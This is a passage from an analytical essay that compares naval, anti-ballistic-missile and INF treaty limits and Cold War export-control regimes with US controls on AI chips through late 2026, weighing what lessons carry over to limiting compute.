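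It is harder to say how much of the cruiser race the treaty caused. Costlow cites the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who thought the conference had ensured that one important class of ship would grow in size and armament. But navies were already competing in light cruisers before the conference met. Five years after the conference, Coolidge still did not believe that competitive building had begun in the unrestricted classes, although some powers had started large programmes. There is stronger evidence that the treaty created the type of ship than that it created the rivalry. The cruiser race was also cheaper than the battleship race it partly replaced.

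The London treaty closed the gap in 1930. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* lists the caps for heavy cruisers as 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan, and for light cruisers as 143,500, 192,200 and 100,450. Japan got 60% of the American figure for heavy cruisers but 70% for light ones, while Britain took more light cruisers to patrol its empire. Because the treaty separated the two classes by gun size, navies began designing large cruisers with many small guns. The U.S. Naval Institute article had already argued that a cruiser with nine to twelve 6-inch guns could beat a treaty cruiser at close range, because the smaller guns fire two or three times as fast. Japan built the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns and replaced them with 8-inch guns once the treaties had lapsed. It also began a carrier, the *Ryūjō*, planned at under 10,000 tons because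 the 1922 treaty did not count carriers that small.

Japan ended the treaty by giving notice in December 1934. Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, explained that Tokyo wanted to abolish the ratio system and had invited the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, replied for the United States that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, which does not require equal armaments. The limits stayed in force until the end of 1936. By then Japan had also left a second London conference.

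The ratio had divided Japan from the start. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō thought it favourable because it limited two powers that could easily outbuild Japan. The treaty also barred the United States from strengthening its bases in the Philippines and Guam, which made it harder for the larger American fleet to fight near Japan. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, another senior officer, Katō Kanji, shouted that war with America had begun, according to Costlow. A ceiling that allowed China 60% of the American stock of chips would probably divide opinion in Beijing in the same way.

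Costlow also blames the treaty for weakening deterrence before Pearl Harbor, because Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next agreement might abolish. This is hard to reconcile with his other lesson that arms control mostly ratifies what governments have already decided. If Congress did not want to build, it might not have built without a treaty either. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency observes that American public opinion favoured naval reduction so strongly that the fleet stayed below even its treaty limits. By the talks of 1935–36, Washington could not credibly threaten to build more, which suggests that a government that stops producing under a limit may lose the means of enforcing it.

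### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and destroys them with interceptor missiles. A country with a good enough defence might attack first, expecting to survive the retaliation, and its rival would probably respond by building more missiles. To avoid both dangers, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the ABM Treaty to stay largely undefended against ballistic missiles. According to the U.S. Department of State's analysis, the treaty barred each side from deploying a defence covering substantially the whole of its territory and allowed regional defences only within set limits.

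The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defence sites each, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each site. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, according to NTI, which made it hard to merge them into a wider shield. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, while the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the site down within months of completing it. The treaty also banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile systems, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

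The drafters took the most care over radars and centred the limits on them because they were the slowest and most conspicuous component. A state could build interceptors in a closed factory and store them, but a national defence also needed very large radars, which take years to build and which satellites can photograph. In the treaty text held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, the silo site could have two large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, and 18 smaller ones.

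To distinguish large radars from small ones, the negotiators defined a radar's "potential" as its mean emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. They set the threshold at three million, which a radar emitting 30,000 watts through 100 square metres of antenna would just reach, as would one with half the power and twice the antenna area. The product is a sensible measure because it largely determines how well a radar can search the sky. Other things being equal, the range at which a radar can search a given region grows with the fourth root of its potential, so doubling the range takes sixteen times the potential. Limiting only power or only antenna area would have encouraged countries to increase the other.

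Neither side could deploy a phased-array radar above the threshold outside the permitted defence sites and test ranges, except for certain purposes. Early-warning radars were legal if they were on the edge of the country and faced outward. Radars for tracking objects in space or checking compliance with treaties could be anywhere.

The parties relied on satellites and other national technical means to check compliance, and took their complaints to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission. The hardest test came in 1983, when American intelligence found a huge phased-array radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory, so it could not qualify as a legal early-warning radar. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States called it a violation, and in October 1989 the Soviet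 foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it was. The Soviet Union then dismantled the radar.

Satellites had found the radar before it was finished, as the drafters had hoped. But settling the dispute took six years because it was about the radar's purpose, not the three-million threshold. The Soviets may also have simply wanted to save money, since building early-warning radars on the permafrost of the far north would have cost more. A chip agreement that exempted, say, medical or climate research would invite the same kind of argument, and a building's purpose is much harder to judge from orbit than the direction a radar points.

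Competition shifted to adding warheads and to building defences against shorter-range missiles. An interim agreement signed on the same day as the ABM treaty froze the number of long-range missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides spent the 1970s adding warheads. The ABM treaty was not the only cause, since the United States had begun doing this in 1970, before the treaty was signed. The treaty also allowed defences against shorter-range missiles, as long as the interceptors could not stop strategic ones. After Iraq fired Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the United States put much more effort into such defences, and the most capable of them began to resemble the systems the treaty banned.

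In September 1997 the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet republics tried to use speed to separate legal missile interceptors from illegal ones. An interceptor that flew no faster than 3 kilometres a second would be legal, provided that nobody tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. Warheads from intercontinental missiles arrive at around 7 kilometres a second, so the limit on test targets left a margin. For faster interceptors the parties kept the limits on test targets but could not agree on which systems were legal, and left each government to judge its own. President Clinton never sent the agreements to the Senate, and they did not take effect.

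The negotiators' task was difficult because an interceptor's speed only partly determines whether it can stop a strategic warhead. Better radar data or a better homing sensor also helps. The negotiators therefore added the rule about targets, which restricted what each side could demonstrate as well as what it could build.

The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and left in June 2002. Finke quotes President George W. Bush's complaint that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and rogue states. The treaty bound only two countries, and the United States left because it had come to worry more about missiles from others, such as North Korea, not because Russia had cheated. A US-Chinese ceiling on chips could end the same way if a third country built up a large stock.

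### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987)

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads. Its main targets were the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe, and the Pershing II and cruise missiles that the United States had placed in Europe in response. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

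Costlow points out that the Reagan administration's approach had barely changed between 1983 and 1987, and attributes the breakthrough to Mikhail Gorbachev's rise. That seems right, so the treaty is weak evidence that good drafting can persuade a reluctant government to sign, though it is much better evidence about verification.

The treaty limited missiles and launchers, and after the deadline the permitted number was zero. Any missile of a banned type was then a violation wherever inspectors found it, so they did not have to agree on a total. The two governments exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and base, watched each other's missiles being burned, blown up or crushed, and could inspect listed sites at short notice until 2001.

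The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, went on producing the SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile with a similar first stage. Fujimoto and Benz overstate the resemblance when they call the two missiles externally identical, but an SS-20 might still have left the factory inside an SS-25 canister. American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and watched its gate around the clock for 13 years. They measured vehicles large enough to carry an SS-20, used X-ray equipment to check the size of the stages inside canisters, and could have a few canisters opened each year. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing. The inspectors stayed out of the production halls, so each side could keep its manufacturing secrets. Inspectors could similarly watch the gates of chip-packaging plants, though chips are far smaller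 than missiles.

At Soviet missile bases, the inspectors could also use neutron detectors to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25, because the SS-20's three warheads gave a different pattern of radiation from the SS-25's single one. Fujimoto and Benz argue more generally that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check against objective standards. They see nothing comparable for judging whether an AI system is dangerous, but a rule that only counts chips does not require that judgment.

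The ban covered only ground-launched missiles, and both countries kept developing missiles of the same range for ships, submarines and aircraft. China, which was not a party, built a large force of ground-launched missiles in the forbidden range. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would have violated the treaty if China had signed it.

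In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Moscow denied this for years, and in January 2019 it displayed what it said was the missile's canister and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's 500-kilometre limit. According to Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, Russia had tested the missile to long range from a fixed launcher and then to less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-range tests from fixed launchers for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. If Coats was right, Russia had used a sensible exception in the treaty to develop a missile it banned.

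Russia countered that the launchers at American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland could also fire cruise missiles, which Washington denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 and within three weeks tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family.

By then nobody could send inspectors to settle the question, because the right to inspect had expired in 2001. Inspections might not have helped much anyway, because a different company, in Yekaterinburg, had developed the 9M729, and Americans had never monitored its gates. Continuous monitoring had given good assurance about the plants it covered, but intelligence agencies still had to find any undeclared programme elsewhere.

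### What carries over to chips

Governments can restrict a component without restricting the finished system. The ABM negotiators restricted radars, which every national defence needed and which a rival could see years before they were operational, instead of trying to define how effective a defence could be. For AI, the nearest equivalent is an EUV machine. High-bandwidth memory is less visible, but a limit on it would take effect sooner.

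The radar threshold is also a useful model for measuring a chip. American export controls already use a measure of the same kind, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. A designer cannot get under it by doing twice as many operations at half the precision. But the measure leaves out how quickly chips can exchange data with memory and with each other, just as the 1997 speed limit left out an interceptor's sensors.

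Almost any threshold leads to designs just below it. The treaty cruiser is the clearest case, and the *Ryūjō* and the claimed 480-kilometre range of the 9M729 fit the same pattern. If the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues took effect, someone would surely offer a cluster of exactly 16 H100-equivalents, the most it allows outside monitored facilities. The draft would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and developers would plan runs that stop a little short. Thresholds are still useful, because a ship of 10,000 tons is much less dangerous than one of 35,000. But before choosing a number, negotiators should ask their own engineers to design the best thing it would allow.

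They should also ask how quickly someone could convert a legal design into an illegal one. Japan could rearm the *Mogami* class because the ships were large enough to carry bigger guns. A chip that only software keeps below the limit raises the same problem, and its owner might be able to convert it in minutes rather than the months a dockyard needed.

Bans are easier to check than caps. Under the INF Treaty, a single banned missile was proof of cheating, while under the naval treaties it took experts to establish that a cruiser was a thousand tons over the limit. Under a cap on chips, an inspector who finds an unfamiliar data centre can't tell whether the country has exceeded the cap until someone counts the chips in all the others. Neither country will accept a ban on AI chips, but a ban on large unregistered clusters would have the same advantage, since a single one would be a violation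 whatever the national total. The cap would then apply only to chips that both sides already know about.

The Washington treaty also has a clause worth copying for chips. Its limits covered both ships that a party acquired and ships built for others within its jurisdiction. A party could not transfer a warship in a way that let it join a foreign navy, or seize for its own wartime use a warship it was building for another country. Chips that a company installs abroad or builds for foreign customers create the same loopholes.

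### Where the comparison fails

A naval limit saved the treasury money from the first year. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found that concern about cost was behind the agreements of the 1920s and 1930s and earlier ones, including the Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817 between Britain and the United States on the Great Lakes. It also found that such agreements failed when a government put imperial ambitions ahead of saving money. AI chips earn revenue, so the economic motive would work at least partly against a limit. A ceiling would therefore need support from people who fear the rival's chips, or AI itself, enough to give up income.

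Private ownership would also make chips harder to limit than warships. The naval treaty limited fleets that belonged to governments, which could order their own ships scrapped. Its main rule for private shipping barred preparing merchant ships in peacetime to carry weapons, except by strengthening their decks to hold 6-inch guns. Most AI chips belong to companies, which would lobby against limits, expect compensation and might sue. Private ownership need not rule out inspection, since the Utah plant inspected under the INF Treaty belonged to a company, Hercules. But Hercules was a single defence contractor with the government as its customer, while a cloud provider has thousands of customers, many of them foreign, who expect it to keep outsiders away from their data.

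Chips are also harder to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* contrasts them with nuclear material, which instruments can detect at a border by its radioactivity. A crate of processors emits no comparable signal, so inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers, factory records and the power a data centre draws. The owner can falsify or disguise some of these.

Construction speed may matter most. The Washington treaty let a navy start building a replacement 17 years after completing the old ship and bring it into service after 20, so rivals had three years to notice and respond. Greece and Turkey, whose fleets were too different to compare by ratio, relied on warning alone: in 1930 they promised each other six months' notice before ordering or starting a new warship. Finke cites Epoch AI's figure of about four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so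 far. At that speed, a government that skipped a six-month notice could have a data centre running before the notice period would have ended.

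## Supplier agreements, from Cold War embargoes to AI chip controls

The countries that make a technology can also restrict a rival's access to it without the rival's consent, by refusing to sell. Such a supplier agreement can start quickly because nobody has to bargain with the rival. But the suppliers have to keep bargaining with each other for as long as the agreement lasts, because each would profit from selling what the others withhold.

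### How a supplier agreement works

Members agree on a shared list of controlled items, defined precisely enough that an exporter can tell whether a product is on it. Each government then writes the list into its own law and issues its own licences. States have been willing to consult each other about sensitive trade, but not to let foreigners decide what their companies may sell.

Any control list covers some harmless sales, so members also need a rule for exceptions. They might allow the sale of a listed machine to a civilian factory if no member objects. Licensing officials usually start from either a presumption of denial, which requires the exporter to justify the sale, or a presumption of approval, which requires officials to have a reason to stop it.

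Members also need a way to put pressure on outsiders, who could make the item themselves or buy it and resell it. The United States does this through its foreign direct product rule, which claims jurisdiction over some goods made abroad with American technology. A Taiwanese factory, for example, may need an American licence to supply a Chinese customer. The rule has a wide reach because virtually every chip in the world depends on some American tools or design software, according to the analyst Emily Kilcrease, quoted in Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Texas National Security Review, 2025).

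### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The main precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom remained a "gentlemen's agreement" rather than a treaty because some governments preferred not to draw attention to their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of dual-use goods such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. A related body, ChinCom, applied controls to China.

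A member could ask for an exception if a listed item had lost its military significance or the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. This worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the embargo was narrow. During the détente of the 1970s, members sought thousands of exceptions a year, and American requests encouraged other members to make their own. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped it improve the guidance of its ballistic missiles.

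The best-known violation came to light in 1987, after American analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers and were harder to track. Investigators found that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that went to a shipyard in Leningrad. The machines may not have been the only reason the submarines became quieter, because John Walker, an American spying for Moscow, had been selling it naval codes that let it learn how easily the US Navy could follow its submarines.

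Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. The French government excused those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". A company that obeys the rules immediately loses the order to one that doesn't, while the military harm falls on the whole alliance and may not appear for years.

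Estimates of what CoCom achieved vary. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, thought in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. But the Pentagon later used documents from a former engineer in the KGB's technology directorate to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Both American figures should be read with some caution, because Mountain was judging a policy he had run and the Pentagon wanted tighter controls when it made its later estimate.

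Lind and Mastanduno conclude that control lists expand, that technology leaks and that enforcement damages alliances. They say lists expand partly because a civilian economy is hard to separate from a military one. In 1976 a Pentagon study, the Bucy Report, argued for controlling know-how instead of products. It even favoured restricting ordinary commercial computers, because they improved Soviet "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. Presidents also used the controls to punish Soviet conduct, such as the trial of a dissident. Members of Congress publicised sales that had gone wrong, so officials learned that it was safer for them to refuse a licence than to grant one.

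Control lists have not always expanded, though. CoCom kept to a narrow embargo in the 1960s, and Washington has loosened its chip controls twice since 2025. Lists may grow when political tensions rise and shrink when tensions ease, though they grow more easily than they shrink. That is still a problem for companies and allies that have to plan around them.

Leakage did less harm than it might have because the Soviet economy made poor use of what it obtained. Factory managers had quotas to meet, and adopting an unfamiliar process meant they might miss them. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, Western companies had usually moved on. Chinese companies compete in world markets and have been far better at absorbing foreign technology, for instance in solar panels and batteries, so the same amount of leakage would harm the suppliers more today.

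The damage to alliances was worst in the early 1980s. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union. It applied them to European companies with Soviet contracts, including contracts for a gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to fulfil the contracts anyway, and Margaret Thatcher complained of being "deeply wounded by a friend". Companies can also respond to controls by designing American parts out of their products. Under strict US export rules, American satellite makers' share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005, although foreign competitors would presumably have gained some ground without those rules.

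### Regimes without a named enemy

Two later arrangements, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement, have no designated target. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes them as informal groups that work by consensus and keep common control lists, which many non-members also use.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), set up in 1987, aims to slow the spread of missiles and drones that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Under its strictest rule, members should by default refuse to export systems able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. It had some early success, as when Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned a joint missile called the Condor II. But it could not stop North Korea from selling missiles, and China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to countries that the United States had refused to supply.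 In 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the rules for slower drones, partly so that American companies could compete. Chip suppliers would face the same pressure if Huawei began exporting good AI chips in quantity.

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom in 1996 and covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its 42 members include Russia but not China. They share information about their exports, but each decides for itself whether to refuse a sale. Additions to the arrangement's control list require consensus, so one member can block them, and SIPRI reports that Russia has been doing so both in Wassenaar and in the Missile Technology Control Regime. Since 2022 Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals. Members have still discussed controls on quantum computers and semiconductors at its meetings, then adopted them as national or EU rules. This avoids the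 veto, but the rules no longer bind Russia and can differ from one country to the next.

China applied to join both regimes in the 2000s, but members had concerns about its proliferation record and the applications stalled. SIPRI suggests reviewing the applications, in the hope that membership would encourage China to bring its export controls closer to the agreed lists. For advanced chips, however, a consensus rule would let China veto restrictions aimed at it.

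### American chip controls since 2022

The US controls on AI chips are only loosely a supplier agreement, because they have no committee and no shared list. The US government writes the rules, applies many of them to foreign companies and presses allied governments one by one to adopt their own. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the US rules.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making advanced chips. Earlier controls had mostly singled out companies such as Huawei, while these covered a whole country. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published by BIS, explains that the agency wanted to limit China's progress in weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance. In it, BIS also defends the speed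 of the original rule, arguing that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts. Chinese companies still got some of that time, and stocked up, because the Netherlands and Japan announced their controls later.

Nvidia responded to the first rule by designing slightly weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that BIS concluded chips allowed under the original controls could train AI models almost as well as the best chips available. In October 2023 BIS changed its performance criteria to cover them. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, where smugglers might buy chips for resale, and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS would presume approval for most buyers in the added countries, but denial for any with a parent company in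 China.

The rules then became harder to follow. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into tiers for chip licences, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. That left companies unsure which older rules survived. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance in which BIS had to confirm that the 2023 rule on Chinese subsidiaries still applied. In 2025 Washington also stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. By August it had allowed sales again, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on minerals.

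A larger relaxation followed in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Sellers must certify that the exports won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before each shipment leaves the United States. The buyer must screen its cloud customers, and the policy forbids military use. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, the administration also wanted 25% of the revenue.

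One condition caps a product's shipments to China at half the number shipped to US customers. This resembles the naval ratios of 1922, but it limits the flow of each product rather than China's total stock of chips. A company with three eligible products could ship up to half the American volume of each, and chips made in China don't count toward the cap. The policy seems to have produced few lasting sales. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia told investors in November 2026 that it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

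Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips legally by renting time on them in foreign data centres. On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on such rentals, which took effect three days later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as aligning remote access with the controls on physical shipments. A supplier of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (about as much as 760 Nvidia H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

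The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several connected sites. The rule can also apply years after the chips are delivered. A data centre owner in Malaysia, for example, would need BIS's authorisation to start renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest videos, is exempt if the parties file with BIS. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

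The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government considers the risk of diversion high. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. BIS also tightened the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make on who owns their chip-design customers, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

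The legal basis for regulating rentals is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends nothing to the user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. Data-centre operators could argue in court that BIS lacks this authority.

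### Whose consent matters, and the MATCH Act

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, estimates that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands and Japan matter most for chipmaking machines, because ASML is based in the Netherlands and Nikon and Tokyo Electron in Japan. South Korea matters for memory and Taiwan for fabrication. The November rule also involves governments outside the old Western alliances, since BIS can hardly check who rents a data centre in Malaysia without Malaysian help.

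None of these governments shares all of Washington's reasons for the controls. China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it poses no direct military threat to the Netherlands. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to limit exports only "under significant duress". South Korean companies reduced their chip exports to comply with American rules, but as of 2025 Seoul had passed no such controls of its own. To keep the group together, Washington gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to send restricted technology below the most advanced level to their own factories in China.

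The main dispute in 2026 has been about maintenance. Chipmaking machines need regular servicing, spare parts and software updates. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced plants, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so. Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 partly to close this gap.

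That spring, Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that the bill would ban sales of immersion DUV lithography machines to anyone in China. The bill would also set a presumption of denial for equipment, parts and support for the plants of five named Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei. The Commerce Department would have 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with allies. If that failed, the United States would apply its own rules to the allies' companies through the foreign direct product rule.

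The MATCH Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Two days earlier, Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports that toolmakers won a late concession that would let them service restricted machines with American permission, whereas an earlier version banned such servicing. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, a generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or a similar safeguard. Beijing had already objected in July, when the three measures were moving into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

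Some American observers expect an effort like the MATCH Act to fail unless Washington negotiates seriously with other suppliers again, according to SIPRI. Washington has been moving away from such negotiation. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contact with foreign governments. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch have a lot to lose from stricter controls, and 150 days is little time to persuade them. The threat may well work, as earlier threats did, but a government that complies under threat has little reason to look hard for violations.

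### What the controls have achieved

No one seriously disputes that restricted chips reach China. The CSIS article cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security that 40,000 to 50,000 were there by late 2023. Lind and Mastanduno cite journalists who found $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips during the second Trump administration. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 chips, or fewer if the smugglers charged a premium. Chinese buyers can set up a shell company in days, and American investigators may take years to expose it.

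*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to congressional investigators that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law.

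These numbers are small beside the 1.12 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten traced to China, but Lamberth and Scharre's point that a few smuggled chips are no use to someone who needs thousands doesn't apply to tens of thousands. A weapons laboratory needs far fewer than that. The controls are therefore weakest against the military users they were originally aimed at, and stronger against companies that want to run AI services for hundreds of millions of people.

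Chinese chips have also improved. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Chinese developers evidently no longer depend entirely on Nvidia to serve a current model. Training a frontier model is more demanding, and DeepSeek's statement does not show that Huawei's chips are good enough for it.

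The best evidence that the controls have an effect concerns the quantity of chips available in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. A comparison of two sites can't measure a national gap, because Chinese companies may spread their chips over more places. Still, one would expect a shortage of chips in a country that can't buy EUV machines and has trouble getting high-bandwidth memory.

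Lind and Mastanduno also suggest that the controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, experts thought it rivalled American models, although the company had trained it on fewer and less advanced chips. Chinese engineers had apparently learned to write more efficient code because chips were scarce. That is plausible, but efficient code is also valuable to a company with plenty of chips, and the same engineers would probably have done even better with ten times the hardware. Lind and Mastanduno's strongest evidence also predates the large data centres of 2026, in which the number of chips has mattered more.

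Huang, a critic of the controls, argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow. If Huawei were short of customers, selling Nvidia chips to China would slow it down. But Epoch AI's comparison suggests that Huawei is short of machines and memory. If so, it can already sell nearly everything it makes, and Nvidia's absence changes its profits more than its output. Washington treats controls on chips and on chipmaking machines as one policy, but chip controls raise demand for Chinese substitutes, while machine controls limit how many of them Chinese factories can make.

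### Turning denial into a bargain

The American rules don't specify any steps China could take to have them lifted. Two proposals would change that by making access to chips depend on how a country regulates AI.

O'Keefe's Chips for Peace takes its name from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology under safeguards. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stopping non-members from undercutting members, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The benefits could be cash, cheap access to models, or computing capacity reserved for a country's own use. A central body would set standards, each government would write them into its own law, and inspectors and other members would check the results. A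 country that broke the rules could lose access to frontier chips and models.

O'Keefe acknowledges three difficulties with the scheme. AI chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium. A member might collect its share of chips and then leave, so the benefits would have to be generous but hard to keep after leaving. The scheme also works best while private companies build frontier AI, because governments are less likely to regulate their own military projects strictly.

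Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without certified AI regulation, with an international AI agency issuing the certificates. It is narrower than Chips for Peace and closer to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It offers countries less, since the reward is permission to buy chips, but that also makes it cheaper for suppliers and simpler to administer.

O'Keefe expects Chips for Peace to look at first like a new CoCom, the kind of institution Lind and Mastanduno advise against. They think a formal regime would force countries such as South Korea to choose publicly between Washington and Beijing, and that some would refuse. Open membership partly meets this objection, because a government would find it easier to join a scheme that China could also join than one directed against China. But they also warn that consensus weakens as controls move beyond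 items with direct military uses, and this applies fully to a scheme that would also regulate AI safety and distribute AI's benefits.

Both plans also have trouble with the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The threat of losing imported chips is strong against Brazil or India but weak against the United States, which designs most of the chips and would have to approve its own punishment. The threat to China weakens as Huawei improves. The suppliers would also have to be willing to honor their offer. If China adopted rules good enough for a certificate, the United States would have to let it buy advanced chips in quantity. Yet the conditions in the H200 policy are partly meant to keep China's computing capability from exceeding America's. An administration with that aim would be tempted to find fault with whatever rules China adopted.

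### Is denial arms control?

By Schelling and Halperin's definition, arms control requires potential enemies to reciprocate, so the chip controls don't qualify. The cooperating countries are friendly with one another, and China gives and receives nothing. In 1982 the French foreign minister accused the United States of declaring "economic warfare" on its allies, and Chinese officials could fairly use the same phrase for a policy meant to keep their country behind.

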